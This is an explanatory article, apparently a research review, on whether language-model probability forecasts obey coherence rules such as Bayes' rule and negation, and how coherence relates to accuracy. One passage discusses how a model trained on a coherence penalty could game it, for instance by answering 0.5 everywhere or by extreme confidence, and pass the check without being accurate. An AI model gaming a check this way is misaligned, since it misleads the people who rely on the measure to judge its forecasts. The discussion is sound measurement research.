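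Models can also violate Bayes' rule when they receive new evidence. Suppose a model assigns a 0.25 probability to a faulty pump having a worn bearing. It also assigns low pressure a probability of 0.9 if the bearing is worn and 0.3 if the fault is something else. Given that the pressure is low, the probability of a worn bearing should rise to 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.225) = 0.50. If the model outputs 0.70, that conflicts with its earlier probabilities, whatever is actually wrong with the pump.

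Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. According to Filbry and colleagues, Chen's team asked models for priors and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses, multiplied the two, and measured how far the models' updated beliefs diverged from the result. They concluded that the models are not consistently Bayesian. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models can update in an approximately Bayesian way but get worse at it over long interactions.

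### Coherent models are usually more accurate

In the stock experiment, the 15 models ranked in nearly the same order by guaranteed profit as by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. For the seven models in Potash's test, the rank correlation between average residual and average error was about 0.8, although GLM was more accurate than expected from its coherence and Gemini was much less accurate than expected.

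The stock forecasters differed little in accuracy. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while their profits differed by a factor of about 100. Next-day returns are so hard to predict that, if they followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who always gave that distribution's probabilities would score about 0.205. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, some of the models were also trained on data from after the forecast dates, so they may have known some of the outcomes.

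Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, studied a wider range of events, using 242 questions from prediction markets and 1,000 generated from news articles. Their forecasters used eight language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The researchers excluded any forecaster that did worse than assigning every event a probability of 0.5.

Their arbitrage metric is also a guaranteed profit, but the bettor trades with a market maker who changes the price during the trade. Someone who moves the price of a true statement from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p. For credences p in a statement and q in its negation, the guaranteed profit is

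−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The arbitrage metric is 0.01 for credences of 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.06 for credences of 0.89 and 0.01. The direct penalty is the same for both pairs, because each sum is 0.10 away from one. The arbitrage metric is higher for the second pair because a small change in a probability near zero or one is a large change in the odds.

The table shows how strongly violations of each rule correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last row uses the error rate on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, instead of a consistency check.

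| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| P(A) × P(B \| A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| MMLU error rate | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional-probability check in the sixth row predicted accuracy very well, with a correlation of 0.92. With so few forecasters and so many checks, some high correlations would appear by luck, so this figure probably overstates how well the check would predict the accuracy of new models. For negation, the rule that coherence penalties use most, the correlation had the wrong sign on the news questions, meaning that more coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The correlation also depends on the metric used. For total probability on the market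 questions, it was 0.20 with the arbitrage metric but 0.77 with a second metric, which measures how many standard deviations the answers lie from those of a coherent forecaster that estimates probabilities by sampling.

### How much of the correlation is automatic

A large residual guarantees a large error somewhere. Let d be the log-odds of a model's direct answer, c the log-odds implied by its other answers and t the log-odds of the truth. By the triangle inequality,

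|d − c| ≤ |d − t| + |c − t|.

The left side of the inequality is the size of the residual, and the right side is the sum of the two errors. If a model's direct answer about the textile plant is 0.45 and its other answers imply 0.30, the residual is 0.65, so the two errors must sum to at least 0.65. Nearly all of the error here is in the direct answer, since the truth is 0.307. A small residual does not guarantee small errors. If a model arrives at 0.70 both ways, the residual is zero but each answer has an error of 1.66.

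Potash acknowledges that this makes part of the correlation mechanical. If the errors |d − t| and |c − t| came from independent normal distributions with the same spread, the residual and the direct answer's error would have a rank correlation of roughly 0.37 from this effect alone. The observed correlations were between 0.40 and 0.62. Mistakes that affect both answers equally would make the mechanical part smaller, because they cancel out in the residual.

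Differences in difficulty explain some of the rest. The correlations pool 50 cases in which the prompt stated every probability with 80 in which the model had to interpret verbal descriptions. The direct answers had an average error of 0.09 in the first group and 0.69 in the second, and the second group also had larger residuals. Pooling the groups therefore produces a correlation even if the residual is unrelated to accuracy within each group.

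Part of the link between coherence and accuracy among the stock forecasters is also automatic. By the accuracy-dominance theorem, replacing Mistral's answers with the nearest coherent ones would lower its Brier score by at least 0.199² / 14 = 0.0028 per event on average. The best and worst models were 0.019 apart, so incoherence accounts for a small share of the error. For GPT-OSS-120B, the guaranteed reduction is less than a millionth. The actual reduction could be larger, but the theorem gives little reason to expect further gains for a model this coherent.

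### Why raising coherence may not raise accuracy

A more capable model can work out probabilities more reliably, which makes its answers more accurate and therefore more coherent. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of the correlation they found between coherence and accuracy.

Model size is one source of such ability. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested five model families and found that larger and more capable pretrained models update their credences more coherently. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that study's correlation between Bayesian coherence and the logarithm of the parameter count as 0.906.

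Reasoning before answering can also improve both coherence and accuracy. Filbry and colleagues had models identify an invented protein from a series of experiments, with every relevant probability in the prompt. Without reasoning, the models' beliefs soon departed from the exact Bayesian answer. After the last experiment, they gave the right protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian choosing its own experiments would have. With reasoning, the three newer models came close to the exact answer. In a game of twenty questions, where the test compared the models' beliefs with their own assessments of each clue, reasoning also made these three models more coherent. Neither improvement involved a coherence penalty.

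More reasoning doesn't always mean more coherence. In Potash's test, the two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900. When different wordings of the same question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent. These results are compatible with those of Filbry and colleagues, who compared reasoning with no reasoning, because all of Potash's models reasoned to some extent.

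Causation can also run from accuracy to coherence, as it appeared to when training forecasters on outcomes reduced their contradictions overall.

The combined consistency score predicted forecasting accuracy slightly better than MMLU scores did on both sets of questions. This is some evidence against the simple explanation that generally abler models are both more consistent and more accurate. But MMLU tests college subjects and is a rough measure of the ability to forecast news, and a skill that MMLU doesn't measure could still improve both consistency and accuracy.

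A more direct test is to change coherence and see whether accuracy follows. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which does this without training:

1. It takes a question and generates a related one, such as its negation.
2. It asks the underlying model for both probabilities.
3. It finds the coherent probabilities that maximise the bettor's guaranteed profit.
4. It returns the new probability for the original question.

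The procedure changes credences of 0.5 in a statement and 0.6 in its negation to about 0.45 and 0.55. The researchers repeated it on its own output for up to four rounds with GPT-4o mini, using negation, paraphrase and total probability. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used, but they didn't reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy.

This doesn't contradict the accuracy-dominance theorem. The arbitrage metric equals the guaranteed improvement in the combined logarithmic score for a statement and its negation, but ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of the two answers. The experiments were small and used a single model from 2024, so a modest benefit might have gone unnoticed.

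The correlation also comes from models that were not trained to pass a coherence test, so those that did well probably did so largely by getting the probabilities right. A penalty rewards any way of passing the test, accurate or not. For example, answering 0.5 to every question about the textile plant gives a residual of zero but an error of 0.81, more than the average error of any model in Potash's table. At the opposite extreme, Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent and is therefore perfectly coherent. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Dragonevskiy tested is a milder case, since its near-zero median exploitability came partly from extreme confidence.

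Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency could exploit the measure in this way. They expect that a model would find it hard to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world, and they suggest drawing checks at random or having an adversary choose them. Even then, the model's picture of the world could be consistent but false.

### A warning that needs no labels

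A contradiction is still a useful sign that something is wrong, even if removing it doesn't make a model more accurate. In Potash's test, answers with residuals above 0.5 had average errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as answers with residuals of at most 0.1. Someone could use such a check to decide which answers to send to a human expert, though for the textile plant it takes five questions instead of one.

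The check works best on less coherent models. For Gemini, 25 of 130 answers (19 per cent) had residuals above 0.5, and they accounted for about 44 per cent of the total error. For GPT-6.1 Sol, only two answers had residuals above 0.5, and they accounted for less than 3 per cent of the total error. More than half of GPT's total error came from answers with residuals of at most 0.1. As models become more coherent, this check will miss a growing share of their remaining mistakes.

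When Gemini's residual was above 0.5, the probability implied by its other answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer in 64 per cent of cases. For Haiku the figure was 28 per cent, so its direct answer was usually better. The size of a residual therefore isn't enough to tell a user which answer to trust, and the user needs some labelled questions to find out which is usually more accurate for a given model.

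Coherence checks are most useful for questions that nobody can grade yet. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks on events that resolve by 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about stock returns two, five and ten years ahead and measured guaranteed profits of 0.007 to 0.008, about four times the figure for next-day returns. Researchers can use these numbers to tell that some of the forecasts are wrong without waiting years for the outcomes.

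A check loses some of this value once developers train on it, because a low score may then reflect the training instead of accurate answers. Developers can reduce this problem by using some rules and question formats only for testing. They should also ask the questions in separate conversations, since a model that sees its earlier answers can give new ones that agree with an earlier mistake.
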